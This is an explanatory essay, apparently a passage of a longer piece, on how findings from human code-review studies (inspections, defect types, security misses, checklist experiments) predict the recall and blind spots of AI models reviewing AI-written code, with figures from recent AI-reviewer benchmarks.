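# What studies of human code review predict about AI models reviewing AI models

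## How code review works and how its success is measured

In code review, someone other than the writer of a change to a computer program examines the change before it becomes part of the program. The writer submits the proposed change, which many teams call a pull request. The reviewer reads the difference between the old code and the new (the "diff"), comments on particular lines, and approves the change, asks for revisions or rejects it. Teams do this to catch defects, but also to keep the code readable and make sure more than one person knows how each part works.

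For most of the history of code review, people both wrote and reviewed the code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. Its amended *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, quoted by Europa Press in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), states that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average engineer now contributes more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several AI agents examine a pull request together, and the company runs it on nearly every pull request of its own. The shift to AI review is slower elsewhere, but *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a figure from GitHub that more than one in five reviews on the code-hosting site involves an agent.

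The best recent figure on how often the same system writes and reviews code comes from a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, which Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. The survey had 377 respondents, all engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire, and 47% said that their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. This figure calls for some caution because CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It also combines arrangements that may work quite differently, such as a model checking its work in the same conversation and a new session of that model that sees only the finished code. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, although 58% said they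 understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

Researchers have studied human code reviewers for fifty years and know a good deal about what they catch and miss. Almost none of those studies were designed with machines in mind. Some of the findings should still apply to AI reviewers, but others probably don't. It helps to know exactly what the researchers watched people do and how they measured the results when judging which findings apply.

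### From the inspection meeting to the review tool

The formal study of code review began in 1976 with Fagan, who described IBM's method in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A Fagan inspection is a meeting, usually of four people with assigned roles. The designer and the coder are responsible for the work, a tester reviews it as someone who will try to break it, and a moderator runs the meeting. Fagan advised choosing a moderator from an unrelated project to preserve objectivity.

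The group first hears an overview. Then each member works alone, studying the documents, a ranked list of the error types found in recent inspections, and a checklist of questions ("Are All Constants Defined?"). At the meeting a reader, usually the coder, explains the logic to the others, covering every branch at least once. When someone recognizes an error, the moderator notes its type and severity, and the group moves on without looking for a solution, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. The writer repairs the errors afterwards, and the moderator confirms that every error is resolved. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

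Fagan put the whole inspection cycle at 90 to 100 person-hours for systems programming, and limited each session to two hours because teams found errors more slowly after that. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, attribute the limited spread of inspections to the time they required, and cite an earlier finding that scheduling wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took. Most organizations moved to what Bacchelli and Bird call modern code review, which is informal, routine and done through a software tool.

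*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how review works at Google, using logs of about nine million reviewed changes. The writer prepares a change, checks the diff and the output of automatic code analyzers, then mails the change to a reviewer. The reviewer comments in a web page whenever it suits them, and the writer revises or replies. Once every comment is settled, the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The median change modifies 24lines, has one reviewer, and takes under four hours from start to finish. Over 80% of changes go through at most one round of revision. The purpose of review has also widened since Google introduced it. One of the company's first employees told the researchers that the main reason for introducing it was to make code understandable, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary.

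So a detection rate from an inspection, where four people had prepared and had only one aim, is a poor guide to how a single Google reviewer with 24 lines and several aims will perform. AI reviewers fall between the two. They review diffs inside the modern tool and answer in minutes, but a team can also give them checklists, separate roles and a single objective, as Fagan did with human inspectors. Inspections were unpopular mostly because they took up many hours of people's time and it was hard to get everyone into one room, and neither is much of a problem for a group of agents.

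### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose a change contains ten defects. A reviewer reports eight problems, of which six are real defects and two are false alarms. Recall is the share of existing defects that the reviewer reports, here 6/10 or 0.60. Precision is the share of the reports that are real defects, 6/8 or 0.75. The two pull against each other, since a reviewer who flags everything has perfect recall and is useless. Researchers therefore often combine them in F1, their harmonic mean:

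F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

A second reviewer finds nine of the ten defects but files forty reports to do it. Recall rises to 0.90, precision falls to 0.225, and F1 drops to 0.36. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The right balance between them depends on the code. For a payment system, catching one more defect may be worth thirty false alarms, but F1 does not account for that preference.

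Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because someone can check each report. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the total number of defects, including those nobody noticed. Fagan gives an early example from a business program at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later unit tests found 8 more. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use revealed none. Fagan calls 38 out of 46 an error detection efficiency of 82%. This equals recall only if no errors remained undetected after those six months; otherwise, recall was lower.

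Kerner notes that only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organizations track defects that escape into production, and 24% said they track no review metrics at all. Most teams that use an AI reviewer therefore cannot tell what it misses.

### What each kind of study can measure

The cleanest way to measure recall is to plant defects in a program, record where they are, and count how many the reviewers find. Researchers then know exactly how many defects they planted, and they can vary one condition at a time, such as the order of the files or what they tell the reviewer about the writer. However, planted defects may be unrealistic, since one invented on purpose may be easier or harder to spot than one a programmer makes by accident. The original program can also contain defects that nobody planted, and a reviewer's report of one may be counted as a false alarm.

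People also behave differently when they know they are being watched. Fagan worried about this, so he drew a second sample of work after inspections had become commonplace at IBM. Experiments that plant defects in code are easier to repeat with AI reviewers, because a model can be given the same defect a hundred times without remembering earlier attempts, as a human would. But if the program is public, the model may have seen the correct version in training, and the planted defect may then stand out for that reason rather than because the model is good at reviewing.

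A second kind of study sorts the comments that reviewers wrote in their ordinary work. Bacchelli and Bird drew 200 discussion threads at random from Microsoft's review tool, printed each of the 570 comments on a card with its thread, and sorted the cards into groups without fixing the categories in advance. Such studies show what reviewers talk about, and have produced one of the field's best-known results, that most comments concern how easy the code is to maintain. They provide no information about missed defects, because reviewers don't comment on defects they haven't noticed.

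Sadowski and colleagues found that most changes at Google receive no comment other than the approval, and it is impossible to tell from the record whether the code was clean or the reviewer overlooked a bug. The Microsoft sample was skewed further towards discussion because it included only threads with at least two comments. Counts of comments by AI reviewers also do not show how many bugs were missed. Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer, but this increase does not measure recall.

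Archive studies try to recover the misses from what happened later. If a reviewer approved a change and a bug then surfaced in it, the reviewer missed something. The hard part is to find the change that caused the bug, and the usual tool for this is SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), who introduced it in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*. Lenarduzzi, Palomba and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers that have applied it at over 200. It works backwards from the repair:

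1. Find a change whose log message cites a bug report, and check the link against the bug database, for instance by asking whether the developer who made the change was responsible for that bug.
2. List the lines that the repair altered or deleted.
3. For each of those lines, look up which earlier change last touched it.
4. Set aside earlier changes that came after the report of the bug, unless other evidence ties them to a bug, since nobody can report a fault before it exists.

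In the paper's example, the fix for bug 42233 changed lines 20 and 40 of a file and deleted line 60. Line 20, which divided a number by zero, dated from February 12, 2003. The other two lines dated from May 23 and June 10. The bug report came in on April 3, so only the February change could have caused it, and SZZ marks that change as "fix-inducing". A researcher can then look up who approved the change, how long the review took and how many people commented.

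Each step can go wrong. Developers mistype bug numbers. One message in the archive of Eclipse, a programming environment, cited bug 53784 instead of 53284. The confidence checks used by Śliwerski and colleagues reject the wrong link but cannot restore the right one, and the researchers linked only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse, and 55% of those in the Mozilla browser project, to any change. A repair may also tidy up unrelated neighbouring lines, and SZZ then marks whoever wrote those. If the repair only adds new lines, such as a forgotten safety check, the algorithm has no old line to trace and finds nothing. This last weakness matters for the study of review because a reviewer can overlook a missing line at least as easily as a wrong one.

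Tests of SZZ's accuracy have been discouraging. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Reproducibility and Credibility in Empirical Software Engineering* (2021) summarizes a test in which F1 for SZZ-based algorithms ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 and true positives never exceeded 63%. The natural reading is that more than a third of the changes the algorithms mark did not introduce a bug. The same researchers point out that some bugs do not come from the lines changed to fix them, and can even arise independently of the code. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) used a better standard, a set of fixes in which developers had named the change that introduced the bug, though these may well be the easiest bugs to trace.

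Even with perfect tracing, an archive study is still only observational. In Eclipse, fix-inducing changes touched about 7.5 files on average, and other changes about 2.6. Large changes also tend to attract more reviewers, so a naive comparison could easily make extra reviewers look harmful. Projects also differ widely. Using the same method, Śliwerski and colleagues marked 11% of revisions in Eclipse as fix-inducing and 42% in Mozilla. A difference in escaped bugs between two teams, or between a team with AI reviewers and one without, therefore needs to be very large before anyone can infer much from it about the reviewing.

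### Which human findings should carry over to models

Even if a finding about human reviewers is solid, whether to expect it from a model depends on what caused it in people. There are roughly four possible causes.

Some findings, such as Fagan's two-hour limit on inspection meetings, come from limits on human attention and time. A model does not get tired and has no other work waiting. It may do worse on long inputs, but that would have a different cause, and the two-hour limit cannot be used to predict the input length at which the problem would start.

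Some problems in human code review come from social relations. Google's developers told Sadowski and colleagues about reviewers who dragged out a review or withheld approval to get their way, and about comments whose tone had hurt the person who wrote the code. A model has no career or working relationships to protect, but I would not entirely dismiss these findings for models, because they learned from text by people who had both. A model could imitate deference to a senior engineer without having the motive for it. This is a guess that needs testing, since the human findings alone don't justify it.

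A third group of findings depends on what information the change displays. In the Google interviews, some misunderstandings also arose because the reviewer did not know why the writer had made the change, whether as an urgent repair or as a small improvement. Bacchelli and Bird consider understanding the change and its context the key to any kind of review. If the diff omits the fact that would expose a bug, a model that sees only the diff lacks that fact just as a person would. These findings should therefore carry over well to models, as should the remedy of supplying the missing context.

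The fourth source is shared training. Programmers who learned the same idioms from the same teachers can hold the same mistaken belief, so one writes the error and the other misses it in review. Two models of one family, meaning models from one developer that share much of their training data, methods or lineage, have far more in common than any two colleagues do. The human finding should therefore apply to them too, and the effect might well be stronger.

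Many findings about human reviewers have more than one possible cause, and each cause may predict something different about AI reviewers. For example, earlier studies that Sadowski and colleagues cite found that reviewers make fewer useful comments as changes get larger. People may start to skim, or a large change may affect files that the diff doesn't show, so that even careful reading would not be enough. If skimming is the cause, a model that processes every line should do much better than people on a thousand-line change. If the missing files are the cause, the model should also make fewer useful comments as changes get larger, unless it has access to the rest of the code.

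## Which defects human reviewers find and which they miss

Most of the problems that human reviewers report would not make a program misbehave. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined 32 code reviews and divided the findings into functional defects, which may cause a failure when the program runs, and evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand, modify or extend but don't change its behaviour. About 75% of the findings were evolvability defects.

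Nine of the reviews took place at a company that makes engineering design software, with more than a million lines of C and C++ in each of its three products. The company kept no detailed records of what its reviews found, so Mäntylä attended and recorded the review meetings and took notes. Developers there tested their code briefly before review, and between one and four colleagues, mostly from the same team, read it before the meeting. The other 23 reviews were a course exercise for university students, who worked in groups on Java classes they had already tested. The researchers counted as a defect anything the review team agreed was a departure from good quality. If they could not tell whether a defect affected the program's behaviour, they counted it as functional.

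The company's reviews produced 388 findings and the students' reviews 371. Excluding false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'. Many concerned documentation, such as an uninformative name or an incorrect comment, and about a tenth concerned layout. The rest were structural, such as duplicated code or a function in the wrong module. Such defects make later work on the code more expensive. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that compared programs with the same functions but different structure. In both, changes and repairs took about a third longer in the badly structured version.

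The functional defects included missing checks, faulty logic and wrong calls to other parts of the program. Neither group reported a timing defect, because the code did not run several threads at once. No one reported a defect in the build system or configuration either, and Mäntylä and Lassenius think a reviewer is very unlikely to detect one by reading code.

In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified over 1,400 changes made between the code that writers submitted and the code that reviewers finally accepted. They studied changes because a review team may agree on a defect and then never fix it. They looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, and found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a Java toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a molecular simulation package written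 mostly in C. Changes to evolvability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and modify, made up 69% of the total in GROMACS, and 75% and 81% in two samples from ConQAT.

Between 10% and 22% of the changes did not follow from any review comment. ConQAT's developers said that writers made nearly all of these on their own initiative. They did so only in tasks where the reviewer had also asked for something, so a reviewer's comment may prompt the writer to recheck the rest of the code.

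The 75:25 split is a stable result, but it describes the mix of problems that reviewers report, which depends on the defects still in the code when it reaches them. Suppose a change contains ten functional and fifteen evolvability defects, and a reviewer catches 60% of each kind. The reviewer then reports six functional and nine evolvability defects, so 40% of the reported defects are functional. If tests remove eight of the ten functional defects before review, the same reviewer will find on average 1.2 functional defects and nine evolvability defects. The functional share falls to 12%, although the reviewer still catches 60% of each kind.

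Mäntylä and Lassenius suspect that something like this explains why one older data set contains far more functional defects than theirs, since the programs in it had passed only a minimal set of tests. AI coding agents commonly run tests before they submit a change, so even an AI reviewer excellent at finding bugs might mostly report readability and structure problems. The mix of reported problems also depends on the reviewer's instructions, because a team can tell its AI reviewer to ignore style.

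### What the 15% figure means

In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft gave a similar figure, writing that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect, while at least half concern long-term maintainability. They drew a stronger conclusion from it, that reviews often fail to find the functional problems that should block a change. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and does not describe the sample behind the 15% or the method for classifying comments.

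The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that a share of comments is not a detection rate. It draws an analogy to smoking, which causes more than 80% of lung cancer cases even though only about 15% of smokers get the disease. Similarly, 15% of comments could cover nearly all the defects in the code if reviewers also comment a lot on other things. The objection is correct, and the Microsoft paper does not report how many defects reviewers missed, so a detection rate can't be calculated from it.

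The post then claims that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half of them would contain a comment about a defect, which is slightly too high. Four comments at 15% each make an average of 0.6 defect comments per review. If these fell at random, about 48% of reviews (1 − 0.85⁴) would have at least one, and fewer would if defect comments cluster in a few bad changes. The post's other figure, that review finds 60% of defects, comes from a 2003 book, written before most companies had adopted quick, tool-based review. The post therefore shows that the 15% figure does not support the paper's title, but it does not establish how many bugs modern reviewers catch.

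Part of the Microsoft argument still holds, because it was also about time. Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers spend six hours a week reviewing, and that the median wait for all approvals is about 24 hours. If reviewers find few serious bugs per hour, a company might reasonably reserve their time for riskier changes, whatever their recall. That reasoning is much weaker when the reviewer is a model that answers in minutes.

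### Security defects in Chromium OS

Researchers traced later bugs at Mozilla back to the code reviews and found that 54% of the reviews had missed bugs. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares the types of security defects that reviewers caught and missed in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. It covers 516 reviews in which a reviewer caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one.

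To find vulnerabilities that reviewers had caught, they searched the comments on 404,878 review requests for 105 words related to security. About half of the words came from a list that Bosu and colleagues developed for *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014), a study of ten open-source projects. The search returned 7,572 comments. Two researchers discarded those that clearly had nothing to do with security, such as a question about an "overflow" setting in page layout, and closely inspected the remaining 1,337. They kept a review only if the reviewer had raised a possible vulnerability, the researchers agreed that the code was vulnerable, and the person who wrote the code had acknowledged the problem, either in words (such as "Oops!") or by changing the code.

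The researchers took the missed defects from the project's bug tracker, which listed 591 fixed security bugs. For 239 of them, they found a repair that had gone through the project's own review system. They traced each repair back to the change that introduced the flaw, using a version of the SZZ algorithm modified to handle repairs that only add lines. For those repairs, this version marks the lines just before and after the addition, because security repairs often insert a missing check next to the operation it protects. The researchers then checked the results by hand.

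They sorted the defects into classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The published counts by class cover 865 of the 890 reviews:

| Class of defect | Caught | Escaped | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Faulty release of a resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Faulty synchronization of threads | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 | 88% |
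| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Faulty handling of exceptional conditions | 58 | 22 | 73% |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 | 72% |
| Faulty initialization | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Exposure of a resource to the wrong parties | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Faulty input validation | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Wrong type conversion | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 | 5% |
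| Insufficient check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 0% |
| Data processing errors | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Reviewers caught every dangerous function call in the sample, such as a call to C's `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. They also caught about 95% of the errors in releasing resources. But they missed about 89% of the input-validation defects and 88% of the access-control defects, which let people do things they have no permission to do.

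These percentages do not measure recall, however, because Paul and colleagues collected the two groups separately, from different records, and the size of each group depends on how thorough each search was. If the bug tracker contained only one in five of the security defects that escaped, the true number of missed release errors would be 20 instead of 4, and reviewers would have caught 71 out of 91, or 78%. For input validation, they would have caught 9 out of 369, or 2%.

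The study design, which medical researchers call case-control, can still support a comparison between classes. In the table, the odds of a catch are 71 to 4 for release errors and 9 to 72 for input validation. The first odds are 142 times the second, and would still be if both classes had five times as many escapes. But the comparison is valid only if each search was equally good at finding every class of defect, and there are reasons to doubt that.

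The keyword list contains "strcpy", "race", "deadlock" and "leak", but neither "validate" nor "sanitize", so a reviewer could have caught an input-validation defect by asking the writer to reject negative numbers without that comment appearing in the sample. A dangerous function call that got through review may also never have become a security bug in the tracker if nobody found a way to exploit it. Both distortions would make the gap look larger than it is. They would have to be very strong to produce a ratio of 142 on their own, so the difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but small differences in the middle mean little.

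Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer needs to know to recognize a defect. Their reviewers tended to catch defects that a few lines of code reveal and to miss those that require running the program or understanding a larger part of it.

The best support for this explanation comes from two classes of defect involving resources such as memory or files. Failing to release a resource is often visible within the function that acquires it. Using a resource after its release may look normal on the line where it happens, since the release can be in another file. Reviewers caught 95% of the first kind in the sample and 5% of the second. The study's statistical model also supports the explanation. Its strongest predictor was the number of directories a change touched, and reviewers were more likely to miss the defect when the change touched more of them.

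Concurrency defects fit the explanation poorly. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two threads reaches shared data first, and a reviewer often has to know what the other thread is doing to notice the problem. Yet reviewers caught 88% of the race conditions in the sample. Paul and colleagues infer that Chromium OS developers have adequate expertise in concurrent programming. That is plausible, but it is a second explanation. Reviewers may find defects they know well and have learned to look for, even when the evidence is not all in one place.

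Other projects show a similar preference. Yu and colleagues, cited in *SeRe* (2026), found that reviewers often flagged race conditions and resource leaks but often missed cross-site scripting and SQL injection, two common flaws in web applications. According to *SecureReviewer* (2025), that work drew on 430,000 review comments, of which fewer than 1% concerned security. Comment counts cannot show whether reviewers are better at finding race conditions or just see more of them.

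### Experiments with known vulnerabilities

Experiments with planted defects can separate these explanations. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' vacations. They did not tell participants at first that the study was about security. Each participant received one of two versions, each with one input-validation flaw.

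In one version, the program inserted an employee ID supplied by the user into a database command without checking it. An attacker could enter SQL code instead of an ID, and the database would run it. This flaw is called SQL injection, and it appears in textbooks and popular jokes. In the other version, the program multiplied the number of vacation days an employee wanted to buy by a price, without checking that the number was positive. An employee who entered minus ten days would receive money instead of paying.

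Of the 80 participants who saw the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who saw the unchecked quantity. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the odds ratio, and the detection rate was about three times as high.

The changed code contained everything a reviewer needed to detect either flaw, so the need for wide context cannot explain why four out of five participants missed the unchecked quantity. The two flaws also have the same root cause and much the same remedy. But SQL injection is a familiar attack, whereas participants had to think of the attack with negative vacation days themselves.

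Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, as did 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity. Some said they had been looking for good programming practice or correct results the first time. The warning helped mostly with the flaw that people already knew how to recognize, and 60 participants still missed the vulnerability. Eight of those who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

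An earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite also found security review fairly ineffective. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have found more partly because they were more willing to report a problem. More experience did not necessarily make the developers more accurate. In Chromium OS, too, people who had done more reviews were no better at catching security defects.

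In the vacation experiment, everyone who received the warning also got a second look at the code, which might have helped by itself. A follow-up, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoided this problem by assigning people to different instructions from the start. It gave 150 participants a 160-line change that registered users for a web service. The change contained two vulnerabilities: it wrote sensitive user data to a log file if a database operation failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

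One group received no special instructions, and a second was told to look for security issues. The other two groups received the same security instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general questions, and the other's had seven questions that were all relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
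| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling reviewers to look for security issues raised detection of the logging flaw from 3% to 46%. The checklists made no significant further difference, even though both included questions that pointed to the two flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, such as the tailored checklist's seven-point lead on MD5, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

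The participants' explanations suggest why the checklists helped so little. Several who missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge to spot it. One had considered MD5 during the review and thought it a good choice, and a question about whether the program uses a strong method does not help a reviewer who already believes it does. A few others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

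Telling reviewers what to look for may improve recall on one kind of defect without helping them find others. In the vacation experiment, 70 of the 146 participants missed the ordinary bug in their first review, and nobody reported it during the second, when they were searching for a vulnerability. This is perhaps an argument for Fagan's rule that a team should have one objective at a time.

### The prediction for AI reviewers

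The human evidence suggests that a reviewer needs three things to catch a defect: access to the facts that expose it, enough knowledge to recognize it, and a reason to look. Models will probably differ from people most in knowledge. The training data of a model trained on much of the public internet includes many discussions of MD5 and SQL injection. But the model cannot determine that a function in another file has already released a resource without access to that file.

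The studies therefore predict that an AI reviewer shown only the change will have high recall on defects visible in the changed lines and low recall on defects that depend on distant code, runtime behavior, or unwritten requirements. It may do worse on this second group than an experienced colleague, who remembers parts of the project that the diff does not show. At the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, reviewers worked in the same area of the code as the writer, and they noticed incomplete features and even defects in code that was not under review.

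A fair test would use the same flaw in two places. In one version of a program, the changed lines both release a resource and then use it again. In the other version, the changed lines only use it, and an unchanged file contains the release. Each version also needs a harmless twin in which the release does not happen. The experimenter can then compare recall with the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless twins that the reviewer wrongly reports:

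discrimination = recall − false-alarm rate

When the code that releases a resource is in an unchanged file, the defective program and its harmless twin produce the same diff. A reviewer that sees only the diff cannot tell them apart and will report both equally often, so its discrimination will be about zero however intelligent it is. Measuring only recall could hide this, because a reviewer that warns about every use of a resource would catch all the defects but also raise a false alarm on every harmless twin.

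That part of the prediction follows almost from logic alone, so a more informative test is to give the reviewer the missing facts. Access to the other files should improve discrimination on defects in distant code, permission to run the program should help with defects of behaviour, and a written requirement should help with violations of it. Each kind of help should do much less for the other two kinds of defect. If a model still misses a defect in distant code when it has access to the relevant file, missing information doesn't fully explain the miss. The model either didn't look at the file or didn't connect it with the change.

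Two of the human results suggest where the prediction might fail. Most people missed the unchecked number of vacation days, even though the flaw was local, because it did not resemble a known attack. If models miss such flaws too, they are strong only on local defects that follow a familiar pattern. Models might do better than predicted on race conditions. These often depend on code outside the change, so a model that sees only the diff should be weak on them, yet the Chromium OS reviewers caught most of those in the sample. If models also do well on race conditions without seeing the rest of the code, the changed lines must often contain enough of a warning sign for a knowledgeable reviewer.

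## Which defects AI reviewers find, miss and wrongly report

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, is the best test so far of how AI reviewers handle local and distant defects. The researchers searched the history of 98 open-source projects for confirmed bugs and had AI agents review the pull requests that introduced them. In half of the 1,000 tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge, while in the rest, reviewers had missed the bug and someone reported and fixed it later. The researchers used the SZZ algorithm to trace the missed bugs to the changes that introduced them, then used a model to remove changes that SZZ had probably marked by mistake. They checked 40 tasks by hand and judged 37 valid.

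Each agent received the pull request's description, the diff and a copy of the whole repository, where it could read files and run code. Nobody told it that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings, most severe first. A bug counted as caught if at least two of three judging models matched it to one of the first five findings.

Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the study, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. That averages to 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 cost about three dollars and took ten minutes.

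Yang and colleagues put the human detection rate on the same bugs at 50%, but only because they chose half of the bugs from those that people had caught and half from those that people had missed. The agent caught about four fifths of the bugs that people had caught and nearly two thirds of those they had missed, so people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark. True recall is probably lower for each, since the benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody has noticed.

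### Local and distant defects

The researchers used a model to label whether each bug was visible from the diff alone, then estimated how this and other features of the task affected the chance that an agent would catch it. Other things being equal, the odds of catching a bug visible in the diff were 2.6 times the odds of catching one that required other files, knowledge of the project or a run of the program. For example, an agent that catches half of the bugs that require more than the diff would catch about 72% of otherwise similar bugs that are visible in it.

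The human pattern should weaken most when the missing fact is in a file that the agent can open and a hurried colleague wouldn't. It should persist when the fact is in someone's head or only appears in use. The agents in this study still did clearly worse on distant bugs than on nearby ones, although they could open any file, which may well have narrowed the gap. Yang and colleagues also found that people were better at catching maintainability problems and agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems, but they report no difference between people and agents in how much visibility mattered.

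Agents, like people, found large changes harder to review. One possible reason is that the agents could report only five findings, and a large change may contain several real bugs that could fill those places. Skimming and lack of access to files don't easily explain the difficulty, since a model processes every line it opens and these agents had the whole repository. Agents also did worse on pull requests that were themselves bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suspect that checking whether the fix worked drew the agents' attention away from anything else it broke.

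The agent opened the file containing the defect in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. These figures don't quite support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that agents fail at diagnosis and not at retrieval. The pull request introduced the bug, so the defective file is normally part of the diff, and the agent would have seen it anyway. When a different file shows why the change is wrong, the agent has to retrieve that file, and these figures don't measure whether it did. When the researchers read a sample of runs, they found that many failures involved knowledge absent from the diff, such as how an outside library behaves.

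The same agents performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 more tasks from two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the performance gap. Private code may depend more on knowledge missing from public training data. The models may also have memorized the public projects, including the later bug fixes.

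These results leave some findings about human reviewers untested. Yang and colleagues sorted bugs by visibility, severity and effect on the user, but not by whether a local bug resembled a familiar one. Their results therefore don't show whether models would overlook a bug like the negative number of vacation days. Yang and colleagues also don't report race conditions separately, although Chromium OS reviewers caught these surprisingly often.

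### Reviewers that see only the diff

Recall is much lower in a benchmark from the software company Nutanix, where most of the reviewers had no access to the repository. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 real software issues with tests, and traces 174 of them to the earlier pull requests that caused them. The researchers gave four models each pull request's description and diff. The best results came from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which each found about a third of the known bugs when made to criticize and revise their own reviews.

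Both models did better on severe bugs. GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium-severity ones. Of the benchmark's 174 bugs, 144 belong to one broad category, errors in the program's logic and structure, so the results provide little evidence about other types. The classification includes categories for concurrency and security bugs, but the benchmark contains neither.

The difference between a third here and about two thirds for Opus 5 could come from the models as well as from repository access. GPT-5-mini was tested in both studies, and its results don't suggest a large benefit from access. With the repository and tools, it caught 33.4% of the escaped bugs in Yang and colleagues' set. With only the diff, it caught 23.4% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 in a single pass and 33.7% after revising its review. The bugs and judges differ, so the similarity between 33.4% and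 33.7% may be a coincidence. A weaker model may also be bad at choosing what to look for in a repository.

A cleaner test would change only what the reviewer sees. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) did this with eight models and 100 pull requests, using the issues raised by human reviewers as the standard. One version of each task contained the diff and a short summary, a second added related code, and a third also added outlines of the tests. No model found more than 31% of the issues, and all eight had lower overall scores with the fullest version than with the diff and summary. For issues that depended on unchanged code in the same file, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when the prompt included the related code.

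Kumar recommends giving reviewers only the diff, but the experiment supports this only weakly. Even the fullest version was only about 2,500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and Kumar aimed to use just 40% of that for the changed code, so the extra material may have displaced part of the diff. The models also had to use whatever context they were given, whereas an agent can look up a function when it needs it. The result may be a good reason to be wary of context that someone else has selected.

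### Reviewers that can run the code

Agents that can run code rarely do. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than the other models, and this sometimes exposed a bug the others had missed. In one task, it installed the necessary development tools and built part of the program to prove that a required file was missing from the published version.

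In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models a harder task, reviewing 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of every label showed that 55 were wrong. The models had the repository and could write and run their own tests. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review before every code submission.

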